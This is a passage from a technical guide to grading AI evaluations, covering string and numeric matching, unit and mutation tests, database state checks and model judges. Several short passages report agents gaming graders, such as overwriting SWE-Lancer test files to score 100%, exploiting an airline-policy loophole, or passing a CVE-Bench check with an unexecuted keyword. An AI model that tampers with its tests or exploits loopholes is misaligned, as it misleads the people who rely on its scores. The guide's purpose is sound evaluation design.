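Suppose the reference is "refund by Friday". The output "We will refund you by Friday" has six words and contains all three reference words, so *P* = 3/6, *R* = 3/3 and F1 = 0.67. The output "No refund by Friday" has four words and also contains all three, so *P* = 3/4, *R* = 3/3 and F1 = 0.86. The wrong answer gets the higher score, so any threshold that passes the right answer also passes the wrong one.

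OpenAI's text-similarity grader offers related measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words or short sequences of words. They have the same weakness, since a single "no" can reverse the meaning of an answer while changing very little of its text. Word overlap suits tasks where the answer is a phrase copied from a document and the likely error is copying too much or too little.

### Comparing numbers

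"0.5" and "0.50" are different strings but the same number, so a grader for numerical answers should convert the output and the reference to numbers before comparing them. It also needs a tolerance, because systems round differently. If *x* is the output and *r* the reference, an *absolute* tolerance *t* accepts *x* when |*x* − *r*| ≤ *t*. A *relative* tolerance *ε* accepts it when |*x* − *r*| ≤ *ε*|*r*|, so the permitted error grows with the magnitude of the reference.

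A relative tolerance permits larger errors as the reference grows, which can let wrong answers through. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, a single-author preprint from September, tested a checker with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, or one part in ten thousand. For a reference of 5,000, the permitted error is 0.5, so 5,001 fails. For 10,000, it is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. For a million, it is 100, so the checker accepts anything from 999,900 to 1,000,100.

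Xin gave the checker answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when the reference was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16% hides this threshold, and a team that tested only small numbers would have found no problem.

A tolerance is appropriate for measurements and rounded results, but counts, years and invoice numbers need exact equality. If the correct answer is the year 1950, even a 1% tolerance accepts any year from 1931 to 1969.

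A tolerance can also be too tight. In CORE-Bench, agents must use a scientific paper's code and data to reproduce its results. The benchmark's developers ran each task three times by hand and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of a further run. Some programs give the same result every time, so the interval shrinks to a single point and a rounded answer falls outside it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The difference is about 0.005, which even Xin's relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would have allowed.

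Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench after fixes, and it's tempting to credit the whole rise to better grading. Anthropic itself also mentions ambiguous task specifications and a less constrained scaffold, the program that runs the model as an agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the benchmark's maintainers, separates the steps:

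| Change | Score of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, original grading | 42% |
| Claude Code as the scaffold, original grading | 78% |
| Eight tasks regraded by hand, one removed | 95% |

About two-thirds of the rise came from the scaffold. The remaining 17 points reflect the tolerance problem, underspecified tasks, correct solutions that used methods the developers hadn't anticipated, and one task whose dataset was no longer online. The maintainers don't say how many points came from the tolerance problem alone. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5, so that score isn't directly comparable with the other models' automatic scores.

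The maintainers add that these faults were hard to see when the best agents scored around 20%. This is expected, because a grader can produce false fails only on good outputs, and there weren't many.

### Comparing formulas

An algebraic answer can have too many equivalent forms to list. A *symbolic* comparison uses a computer algebra system, such as the Python library SymPy, to parse the answer and the reference, subtract one from the other and simplify the result. If the result is zero, the two are equal. For example, this method matches (*a* + 5)(*b* + 2) with *ab* + 2*a* + 5*b* + 10.

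The parser has to be able to read the output, and it often can't if the output includes words or unusual notation. Simplification can also be slow, so checkers set a time limit. Xin allowed five seconds per answer. A crash or a timeout may count as a fail, even when the answer was correct.

An equivalence check can also accept answers it should reject. If the task is to factorise *x*² − 1, the reference is (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), and an output that just repeats *x*² − 1 passes because the two are equivalent. "17 × 23" would also pass as an answer to "What is 17 × 23?" When the form of the answer matters, the grader has to check the form separately.

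### One answer, seven comparisons

Suppose a task asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the reference is "0.5". The table below shows four correct outputs followed by two wrong ones. The numeric and symbolic checks remove a final full stop before parsing the whole output.

| Comparison | "1/2" | "0.5" | "0.50." | "The answer is one half" | "10.5" | "Either 0.5 or 0.25" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
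| Exact match | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Exact match, final full stop removed | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Substring "0.5" | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Pattern `^0\.50*\.?$` (extra zeros and a full stop allowed) | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Token F1 of at least 0.5, words split at spaces | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
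| Decimal number within 0.001 | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Symbolic equality | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Only the substring match passes the wrong answers. It accepts "10.5" because that string contains "0.5". Matching at word boundaries would prevent this error but not the last case.

The symbolic check does best here, but it still rejects the answer written in words. Extraction errors can also remove its advantage. If the program took the first number from each output, "1/2" would become 1 and fail, while "Either 0.5 or 0.25" would become 0.5 and pass.

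### How often correct answers fail

To find false fails, someone usually has to decide which rejected answers were correct. Xin avoided this by starting with answers known to be correct and rewriting them in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or using a different LaTeX command for a fraction. If a checker accepts the original but rejects the rewrite, it has made an error. The audit combined 4,990 reference answers with 43 kinds of rewriting, including the deliberate errors described above, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

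| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% |
| Cascade: exact match, then numeric, then symbolic | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% |

The cascade, the same checker that accepted the off-by-one answers, never rejected a rewrite it could parse. Its only losses here were from crashes or similar failures. Math-Verify, the library Hugging Face used to repair its leaderboard, always returned a verdict but rejected many correct answers. With either setting, it accepted the LaTeX code for one half but rejected the same code followed by a full stop.

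These percentages are not fully comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle. The totals behind them therefore range from 22,953 to 31,266. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade had a slightly higher rate than the string normaliser.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures for Math-Verify's default setting, which suggests that much of the problem is easy to fix. Their share is that high partly because they made up half of the rewrites in the test. Answers in set notation failed just as often, at about 37%, but caused only 3.8% of the failures because there were so few of them. Xin warns that real outputs don't contain these variants at equal rates, so the audit can't be used to estimate how many points a model would lose on a benchmark.

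A team can use this method to test its own grader in a few minutes by adding a full stop, a line break or a unit to its reference answers and running them through the grader.

The best-known figure for false fails on real outputs comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four responses to each problem in a large mathematics dataset. They collected the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had marked wrong. Two language models regraded these, and a response counted as correct only if both models marked it correct. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were false fails. In a manual check of 200 of the 87,000, all but one were correct.

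The paper's abstract says that over 38% of "model-generated responses" suffer from false negatives, but this is a percentage of the rejected responses only. Flag precision was therefore at most about 61.5%. The false-fail rate *a* was much lower. There were about a million responses in total (four to each of more than 250,000 problems), so if nearly all those outside the rejected set were correct and passed, *a* was roughly 10%. That is close to the 14% that Huang and colleagues found for similar checkers.

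The true share of false fails could be higher than 38.5%, because the manual check covered only responses that both models had accepted and so left out any correct ones that either model had rejected. The result also comes from one small model and one checker.

Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause of failure was ordinary language in the response or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. In Xin's rewrites, whitespace and punctuation caused the most failures, but those rewrites mostly tested small changes to mathematical notation, which a program can generate safely. A team should expect both kinds of failure, and cleaning up punctuation will fix only some of them.

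False fails also affect training. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for about 50% of the problems. When language models regraded the responses, the figure was 35%. A problem where every response scores zero teaches the model nothing in this kind of training. The researchers added a small model to recheck rejected answers, one of the combined designs that a later section compares with the alternatives.

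### Asking for a format

The easiest way to avoid many of these errors is to tell the system how to answer. With the instruction "Give the probability as a decimal with two places, on the last line, after the word 'Answer:'", all four correct coin answers become "Answer: 0.50", and an exact match is enough to grade them.

ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains how WebArena-Verified used this approach to replace its model judge with exact matching. The task text now specifies the structure of the answer. An agent that might have returned the plain text "Quest Lumaflex™ Band" in the original benchmark now returns a structured record with the action it performed, whether it succeeded, and a list of results containing that product name. The answer therefore has a known location and type. Requiring an explicit status should also make it harder for an empty reply to pass as "not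 found".

The prompt has to request answers in a format the checker can read. When Xin put answers inside `\boxed{}`, the string normaliser accepted none of them, because it is designed to run after another program has extracted the answer. Math-Verify accepted 75.1% on its default setting. Both checkers worked as designed, but a team that used this prompt with the string normaliser alone would have reported a score near zero.

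An evaluation with a required format also measures whether the system follows the format. Zhu and colleagues accept this and note that benchmark users normally count a format error as a real failure. Counting it that way is right when another program will read the output, since an invoice system can't use an amount in the wrong field. But if the score is meant to measure mathematical ability, it's misleading, as the leaderboard case shows.

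Reporting format compliance and accuracy among readable answers separately distinguishes formatting failures from wrong answers. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs follow the format and 68 of those are correct. The overall score is 68%, format compliance is 80%, and accuracy among readable answers is 85%. The 85% can overstate the model's ability if the model loses the format mainly on hard problems, for example by running out of space before it reaches an answer. Someone should read the 20 outputs without a readable answer before deciding which number to use.

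### Counting refusals by phrase

Safety evaluations often test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A simple string grader counts an output as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that" or "I'm sorry". Matching against a list of phrases leads to the same kinds of errors as matching against a reference answer.

A grader that searches for listed refusal phrases will count "I'm sorry to hear that. Here is how to do it" and "I can't help with that, but in general the steps are as follows" as refusals, although both comply. These false passes are the more dangerous error because the evaluation records harmful help as a refusal. The grader will also count "Let's talk about something safer" as compliance, although it is a refusal, because it contains no listed phrase. Garbled output that helps nobody counts as compliance for the same reason.

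The bigger problem comes when a new version of the model words its refusals differently. In an invented example, both versions refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests and comply with 10, and the grader counts three of the 10 harmful answers as refusals because they begin with an apology. The old version uses a listed phrase in 80 of its refusals, so the grader reports a refusal rate of 83%. The new version redirects people more politely and uses a listed phrase in only 55, so the grader reports 58%. The reported rate falls by 25 points, although the actual rate is still 90%.

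A longer list of phrases would catch more of the polite refusals, but it would also match more harmful answers that contain those phrases. The phrase count is still useful as a quick check for changes if someone reads a sample of both matched and unmatched outputs whenever the count changes and after every change of model, since behaviour can change while the count stays the same.

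## Running tests and inspecting the final state

Many tasks have no single correct text to compare with. Two programs can do the same job with almost no lines in common, and an agent that books a flight changes a database instead of writing an answer. For such tasks, a code grader runs the system's output or checks what the system changed.

### Unit tests

A *unit test* calls a small piece of code, usually one function, with a chosen input and checks the result. To grade a bug fix, the evaluator takes the project as it was before the fix, applies the model's change (its *patch*) and runs two groups of tests:

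- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch in place. They check that the bug is gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both with and without the reference patch. They check that the model hasn't broken something that used to work.

SWE-bench counts a task as solved only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. Both groups are needed because an empty patch would pass all the pass-to-pass tests, and a patch that fixes the bug but breaks other features could pass all the fail-to-pass tests.

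Unit tests show how code behaves only on the inputs that somebody chose, and they don't check whether a colleague could read it.

Suppose the task is to write a function `refund(price, days)` for a shop. A customer who returns an item up to and including day 30 gets the full price back. Up to and including day 60 she gets half, and after that nothing. The grader has three tests, all for an item that cost 100. They expect a refund of 100 after 10 days, 50 after 45 days and 0 after 90 days. A model submits this:

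```python
def refund(price, days):
    if days < 30:
        return price
    if days < 60:
        return price / 2
    return 0
```

All three tests pass, but a customer who returns the item on day 30 gets 50 instead of 100. A fourth test, `refund(100, 30) == 100`, catches the mistake.

### Measuring the strength of a test suite

*Coverage* is the share of the code that the tests execute. *Branch coverage* counts both outcomes of every condition, so the tests must include a case where `days < 30` is true and one where it is false. The three original tests reach 100% branch coverage of the submitted function and still miss the bug. Measuring coverage helps find code that no test has run, but a high figure doesn't mean that the tests would detect a mistake.

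*Mutation testing* measures that more directly. A program makes copies of a correct solution, each with one small change, and runs the tests on each copy, or *mutant*. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. Otherwise, it survives. The correct solution here is the function above with `<=` in place of `<`.

| Change to the reference solution | Three original tests | Day 30 added | Days 30 and 60 added |
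|---|---|---|---|
| `days <= 30` becomes `days < 30` | survives | killed | killed |
| `days <= 60` becomes `days < 60` | survives | survives | killed |
| `price / 2` becomes `price * 2` | killed | killed | killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | killed | killed | killed |
| Share killed | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The author can also use a surviving mutant to work out which test to add. The mutant with `days < 60` differs from the reference only on day 60, so the tests need a case for that day.

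The tests could catch every one of these mutants and still pass an incorrect function. All five use a price of 100, so a function that ignores the price and returns 100, 50 or 0 depending on the day would pass.

### Generating the inputs

In a *property test*, the author states a rule that must hold for every input, such as that a refund never exceeds the price, and a program generates inputs to look for a violation. The function that ignores the price breaks this rule when the program tries a price of 20. The author doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input, but the test detects only violations of the stated rule. The submitted function with `days < 30` would pass because it never refunds more than the price.

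A *fuzz test* runs the code on many random inputs. On its own it detects little more than crashes, so evaluators usually compare each output with that of the reference solution, which is called *differential testing*. The submitted function gives a wrong refund for only two of the 91 whole-day values from 0 to 90. If the test picks each input evenly from that range, one input has about a 2% chance of exposing the bug, and 100 inputs have about an 89% chance.

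The generator has to vary every property of the input that could affect the output. KernelBench asks models to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Its fuzz tests filled the input arrays with random numbers but never changed the arrays' shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. They also warn against inputs that can't affect the output. For example, relu(*x*) returns *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, so a kernel that always returns 0 passes every test that uses only negative inputs.

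Differential testing also depends on a correct reference. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. One reference solution, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December because a condition lacked brackets. A fuzz test that compared solutions with that reference on 31 December would fail every correct one.

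### How often tests accept wrong code

HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. After correcting the reference solutions, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs per problem, and a program altered these to produce up to 1,000 more. With about 80 times as many tests, almost all the scores of the 26 models they tested fell. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. The largest drop was 19.3% of a model's original score when models had one randomly sampled attempt per problem, and 28.9% when they needed only one success in 100 attempts. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

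The models tested are now outdated, but the experiment also compared ways of choosing tests. Liu and colleagues added a few of the new tests to the originals, each time trying to find the smallest set that matched the full collection in one respect. A lower score in the table means the tests caught more wrong solutions.

| Tests used | Tests per problem | GPT-4 | CodeGen-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 10 | 88.4% | 29.3% |
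| Same branch coverage as the full set | 11 | 86.0% | 28.7% |
| Same mutants killed | 11 | 82.9% | 29.3% |
| Same wrong solutions from other models caught | 14 | 78.7% | 25.6% |
| All three criteria | 16 | 78.0% | 25.6% |
| Full set | 764 | 76.2% | 25.6% |

Tests chosen for catching mutants (copies of a correct program with small bugs added) caught more of GPT-4's errors than tests chosen for coverage, but they caught none of the extra errors made by CodeGen-6B, a much weaker model. Tests chosen for catching other models' wrong solutions caught the most errors from both. A team can apply this by saving every wrong output it finds and checking that each one fails at least one test.

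Extra tests can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that extended the tests for MBPP, another set of Python problems. Of the solutions the extended tests rejected, the original tests had accepted 15.3%, and on inspection only about half of these were wrong. In another study they cite, language models wrote new tests to close gaps in existing ones, and 61.9% of the time the new tests rejected the reference solution. It makes sense to run any generated test on the reference solution before adding it.

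Real projects have the same weakness. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench and looked for patches that behaved differently from the reference patch. In one task, a plotting library's curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test left out the same points from both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each input separately and then raised an error if their lengths differed, so it crashed when only *x* had a gap.

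Researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong. They also found a fault in how SWE-bench extracted test names from a printed log. When an entry ran over two lines, it could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the name. An improved parser exposed 79 wrong patches. A grader that runs code can still give wrong results if it then reads the test output with careless string matching.

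Together, the two repairs changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard, or 24.4%. (Zhu and colleagues cite this as 24% of the top 50 positions.) The scores moved much less. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the second-place agent. Small grading errors can reorder a leaderboard when its entries are this close. The true number of wrong patches may be higher, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent had passed and finds only the errors that the new tests trigger.

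In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker deliberately searched for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found one on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. That is the share of tasks with an exploitable gap, and ordinary models will produce such patches less often.

### Code that passes but nobody would merge

Tests can also pass working code that a project's developers wouldn't use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. It passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects without changes.

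Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of them, roughly a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job. The sample is very small, the reviewers were not the projects' own developers, and both projects have strict standards.

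A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed some of these problems. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

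METR treated that 68% as the best rate a model could reasonably reach and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a 34% merge rate becomes 50%. On average, merge rates were 24 percentage points below test scores after this adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Test scores also rose faster than merge rates from one model to the next, but METR considers that evidence weak because the result depends on which models are included.

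The number of false passes among these rejections depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and the tests should have caught those. They rejected others for poor code quality, which are false passes only if the evaluation is meant to measure whether a team could use the code as it is, not just whether it works.

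The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

METR also looked for false fails by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audits suggest that this happens more often, but OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample was also small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

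### Schema checks and static analysis

Some code graders read the output without running it. A *schema check* compares the output with a description of the fields it must contain, their types and their permitted values. For the Denver booking, the schema might require a flight number, a date and a status of either "booked" or "failed". The check catches a missing date or a status of "maybe". It doesn't verify that the values are true, so a record with the status "booked" passes even if no reservation exists.

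*Static analysis* looks for problems in source code without running it. In an example evaluation for a coding agent, Anthropic uses ruff to find style faults, mypy to find mismatched types and bandit to find insecure patterns. Tools like these could have flagged the formatting and type problems in METR's 2025 study, but not the faulty `refund` function, which is tidy code that gives the wrong refund on two days.

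### Inspecting the final state

To check the final state, the evaluator starts each trial from a known state, lets the agent work, and then queries the database or reads the files. WebArena checks the shop's database to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page alone doesn't prove it. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a whole computer, inspects files, application settings and databases. These checks detect only what the environment records, so they miss a rude reply or a lucky guess.

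A grader should check directly whether the agent succeeded, rather than look for a sign that usually accompanies success. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent uses the command `SLEEP` to make a database pause and infers information from the delay. The grader only searched the database's log for the word `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query, even where it would never run. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated success by 32.5 percentage points.

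State checks also fail when the environment changes. Some OSWorld tasks used live websites, and redesigns of those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the benchmark's browser section. As a result, one agent's score in that section was 28 points too low.

A more common fault is to check only the intended change. Suppose the agent books the right flight to Denver but also cancels the customer's return flight. A grader that looks only for the new reservation will pass the trial. To catch the cancellation, the grader can save a copy of the database before the trial, compare it with the final version and list every row that the agent added, changed or deleted. The list might contain the new reservation, a new login time and the cancelled return flight. The task requires the reservation and the login time is harmless, but nothing in the task permits the cancellation, so the trial fails.

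τ²-bench catches this kind of damage because it compares the whole database. Requiring every field to match can cause false fails, though, if two correct runs produce different timestamps or booking numbers, and the grader should ignore those fields. Even a full comparison misses effects outside the database, such as an email sent to the wrong customer, unless the test environment records outgoing messages.

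When the correct final state is the same as the starting state, comparing the whole database can't catch an agent that did nothing. The do-nothing agent passed τ-bench's impossible tasks this way. When the agent should refuse a task, the grader also has to check that the agent did some work, such as telling the customer why the ticket can't be changed.

The system under test must not be able to alter the grader. On the programming benchmark SWE-Lancer, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything.

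### Checking the result or the path

A *tool-call check* reads the transcript to see which tools the agent called, with what inputs and in what order. This check alone shows what the agent tried to do, but not whether the agent succeeded. In the failed Denver trial, for example, the agent called the booking tool, but the tool returned an error.

Anthropic advises against requiring every agent to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the evaluation's designer didn't expect. For example, one agent might look up the customer before searching for flights, and another might do so afterwards. If both book the right flight, a check for a fixed order wrongly fails one of them.

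The loophole Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench is a harder case. The airline's policy did not allow changes to basic economy flights, but it let passengers switch cabin class, and tickets in the other classes could be changed. The model upgraded the customer, then changed the flight. The grader was set up to pass a refusal, so the trial failed.

τ²-bench was already checking the result here. Its mistake, if it was one, was to accept only one final state, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that a state check include every state that a successful agent could reach. Even so, the result is easier to repair than a path. To accept the upgrade, the author adds one more permitted final state. A path check would need every order in which an agent could look up the customer, read the policy, upgrade the cabin and change the flight.

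Whether the upgrade should count as success still depends on what the airline intended. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model stopped using the loophole once the policy explicitly prohibited changes by any route.

Checking the path is necessary when the failure is the step itself. If a support agent pays a refund without verifying who is asking, the customer's account can look exactly as it would after a proper refund. Anthropic's example evaluation for this kind of agent checks that the refund went through, and also requires a call to a tool named `verify_identity`. Looking only for the tool's name is too weak, as four invented trials show:

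| What the agent did | Refund is in the database | `verify_identity` appears | Same customer verified successfully before the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified the customer, then paid | pass | pass | pass |
| Paid without verifying | pass | fail | fail |
| Paid, then verified | pass | pass | fail |
| Paid although verification failed | pass | pass | fail |

The check in the last column tests only the one rule that matters, so the agent can do everything else in any order. The same kind of check works for an agent that must get approval before it deletes files, or must never open another customer's records. Each rule concerns a particular action, so the grader can look for that action in the transcript and ignore the agent's other steps.

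## Asking a model to grade

A team can use a model grader for failures that code can't detect, such as a support call summary that leaves out a promise. Code can check that a refund went through and that the agent verified the customer first, but people can word a promise in countless ways.

### What the judge sees and returns

The judge's prompt always includes the output under test. Depending on the failure it is looking for, the judge may also need the original question, a reference answer, a rubric or the transcript. To find promises missing from a call summary, it needs the call as well as the summary. One item in Anthropic's example evaluation of a support agent is whether the agent's response was grounded in the result of a policy look-up. A judge can decide that only if its prompt includes the result.

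The grading prompt that Albert published shows the judge an answer and a rubric but not the question, so the rubric has to supply all the context. In one of his tasks, a user asks the assistant to email Jane, but the assistant can't send email. According to the rubric, a correct answer declines and may offer a draft, but may not ask for Jane's address. The judge reasons inside one pair of tags, then writes "correct" or "incorrect" inside another. A program reads the word between the second pair and stops with an error if the tags are missing.

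That program applies string matching to the judge's reply, so it can make the usual extraction mistakes. For example, if it searched the whole reply for "correct", it would also match "incorrect".

A judge can return several kinds of answer:

| Reply | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | One stated failure | Shows no degrees |
| Label from a list | Sorting failures by type | The labels must not overlap |
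| Score, such as 1 to 5 | Degrees of quality | Someone must define the difference between a 3 and a 4 |
| Preference between two outputs | Choosing between two versions | Both outputs may be bad |

It is usually best to start by asking the judge for a pass or fail verdict. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, compared the verdicts of three judge models with those of people. With two possible verdicts, agreement measured by macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict) was between 0.72 and 0.76. When the judge could also give partial credit, it fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Part of that drop occurs because chance agreement is less likely with three options than with two, but people may also disagree about what "partial" means.

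Several pass-or-fail verdicts can be combined into a finer score. In *FrontierScience* (2026), each open-ended research question has a rubric of pass-or-fail items worth ten points in total, and an answer succeeds if it earns at least seven. The legal grading prompt in *JudgmentBench* (2026) requires the judge to write an entry for every rubric item, even if the answer is a refusal, and to copy the item's text exactly. This lets a program detect any item the judge skipped.

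### A vague prompt and a precise one

The support manager from the earlier example wants a judge for her call summaries. Her first prompt is short:

```text
Here is a support call and a summary of it.
<call>{call}</call>
<summary>{summary}</summary>
Is this a good summary? Answer PASS or FAIL.
```

In one call, the representative says that a replacement parcel will ship today and that the company will refund the delivery fee by Friday. The summary reads: "The customer's parcel arrived damaged. We apologised, confirmed her address and arranged a replacement, which ships today."

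The summary is accurate, clear and short, so a judge with this prompt could reasonably pass it. The next person to speak to the customer won't know about the refund, but nothing in the prompt makes that a reason to fail. The manager's second prompt contains the statement that she worked out from her notes:

```text
Check a summary of a support call for one fault: a missing promise.

A promise is a statement by our representative that the company will do something specific for the customer. "We'll refund you by Friday" is a promise, but "I'll see what I can do" is not. The customer's promises don't count.

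<call>{call}</call>
<summary>{summary}</summary>

1. Quote every promise in the call.
2. For each promise, quote the words in the summary that report it,
   or write "missing". The summary must give the action and any
   deadline. The wording may differ.
3. End with exactly one of these lines:
   VERDICT: PASS     (no promise is missing, or the call has none)
   VERDICT: FAIL     (at least one promise is missing)
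   VERDICT: UNKNOWN  (the call record is cut off or unreadable)

Ignore length, style and every other fault.
```

A judge that follows these steps quotes two promises, finds the replacement in the summary, writes "missing" for the refund and fails the summary. If the judge overlooks a promise, the manager can see from the quotations that it went wrong in step 1. The "unknown" option follows Anthropic's advice to give the judge an option for cases where it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent an answer. The manager should count those cases separately and read them herself.

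*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives similar rules to a model that writes grading criteria. Each criterion should cover one requirement and include the fact or behaviour that counts as passing. It should allow other valid methods and shouldn't require length or detail that the task didn't require.

Model judges don't always follow a precise rule. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a model labelled the skills mentioned in job advertisements. Under its prompt, a single mention of mentoring counted as evidence of communication skills only if the advertisement elaborated on it or gave other signs. The model occasionally applied such rules inconsistently, even after the researchers refined the prompt.

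### With or without a reference answer

Many questions have a correct answer that can be expressed in too many ways for a string grader to recognise. A model judge can compare the output with a reference answer or work out for itself whether the output is right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the reference helps. The study collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts labelled each response as correct or incorrect, and the study excluded the 13% on which they reached no clear verdict. It then compared the judges' verdicts with these labels, separating the questions that the judge model had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

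| Judge | Got the question right: no reference | Got it right: human reference | Got it wrong: no reference | Got it wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

The figures are agreement scores, where 1 is perfect agreement with the analysts. Without a reference, all three judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer. Giving a judge its own answer as the reference hardly helped GPT-4o or Phi-4 on those questions, and raised Llama's score only to 0.34. With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with model-written references.

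The benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because the analysts saw the same reference answers when they made their labels. Newer judges will also be able to answer more of the questions correctly without a reference. But the systems they grade improve too, and Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without references whose catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the system it was grading got stronger. A judge without a reference is therefore least reliable when it grades strong new models.

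The reference answers given to a judge can be wrong too. MT-Bench, the 2023 benchmark that helped establish the use of model judges, came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers to its math and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

For the call summaries, someone could list the promises made in each test call. The judge would then only have to check the summary against the list, and the team could reuse the list for every new version of the summariser.

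### One rubric or separate criteria

When a rubric has several criteria, a judge can apply them all in one call, or each criterion can get its own. Anthropic recommends a clear rubric for each dimension of a task and an isolated judge for each one. A study from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, seems to recommend the opposite. In April 2026, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

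- *Single rubric*: the judge gets the instructions, the scoring scale, the task and the output in one prompt.
- *List of items*: the judge gives each item on the experts' checklist a 0 or 1 in a separate call, and a program adds them up.
- *Criteria decomposition*: another model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program chooses their weights using synthetic examples.
- *Metaprompting*: another model rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
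- *Prompt optimisation*: a tool called DSPy searches for the prompt with the lowest error on synthetic examples.

Their five judge models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini versions of the last two. The judges graded four sets of outputs that experts had already scored. PERSUADE contains school essays, HarmBench contains replies to harmful requests, and BioTAQ contains long answers about biology. TwistDNA contains records of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. Averaging RAND's results over the five judges gives these errors, where lower is better:

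| Expert-scored set | Single rubric | List of items | Criteria decomposition | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 12.9% | not run | 15.6% | 13.5% | 25.8% |
| HarmBench | 11.9% | not run | 25.7% | 45.4% | 20.5% |
| BioTAQ | 16.8% | 14.6% | not run | 18.2% | 21.5% |
| TwistDNA | 5.8% | 9.2% | not run | 11.7% | 19.0% |

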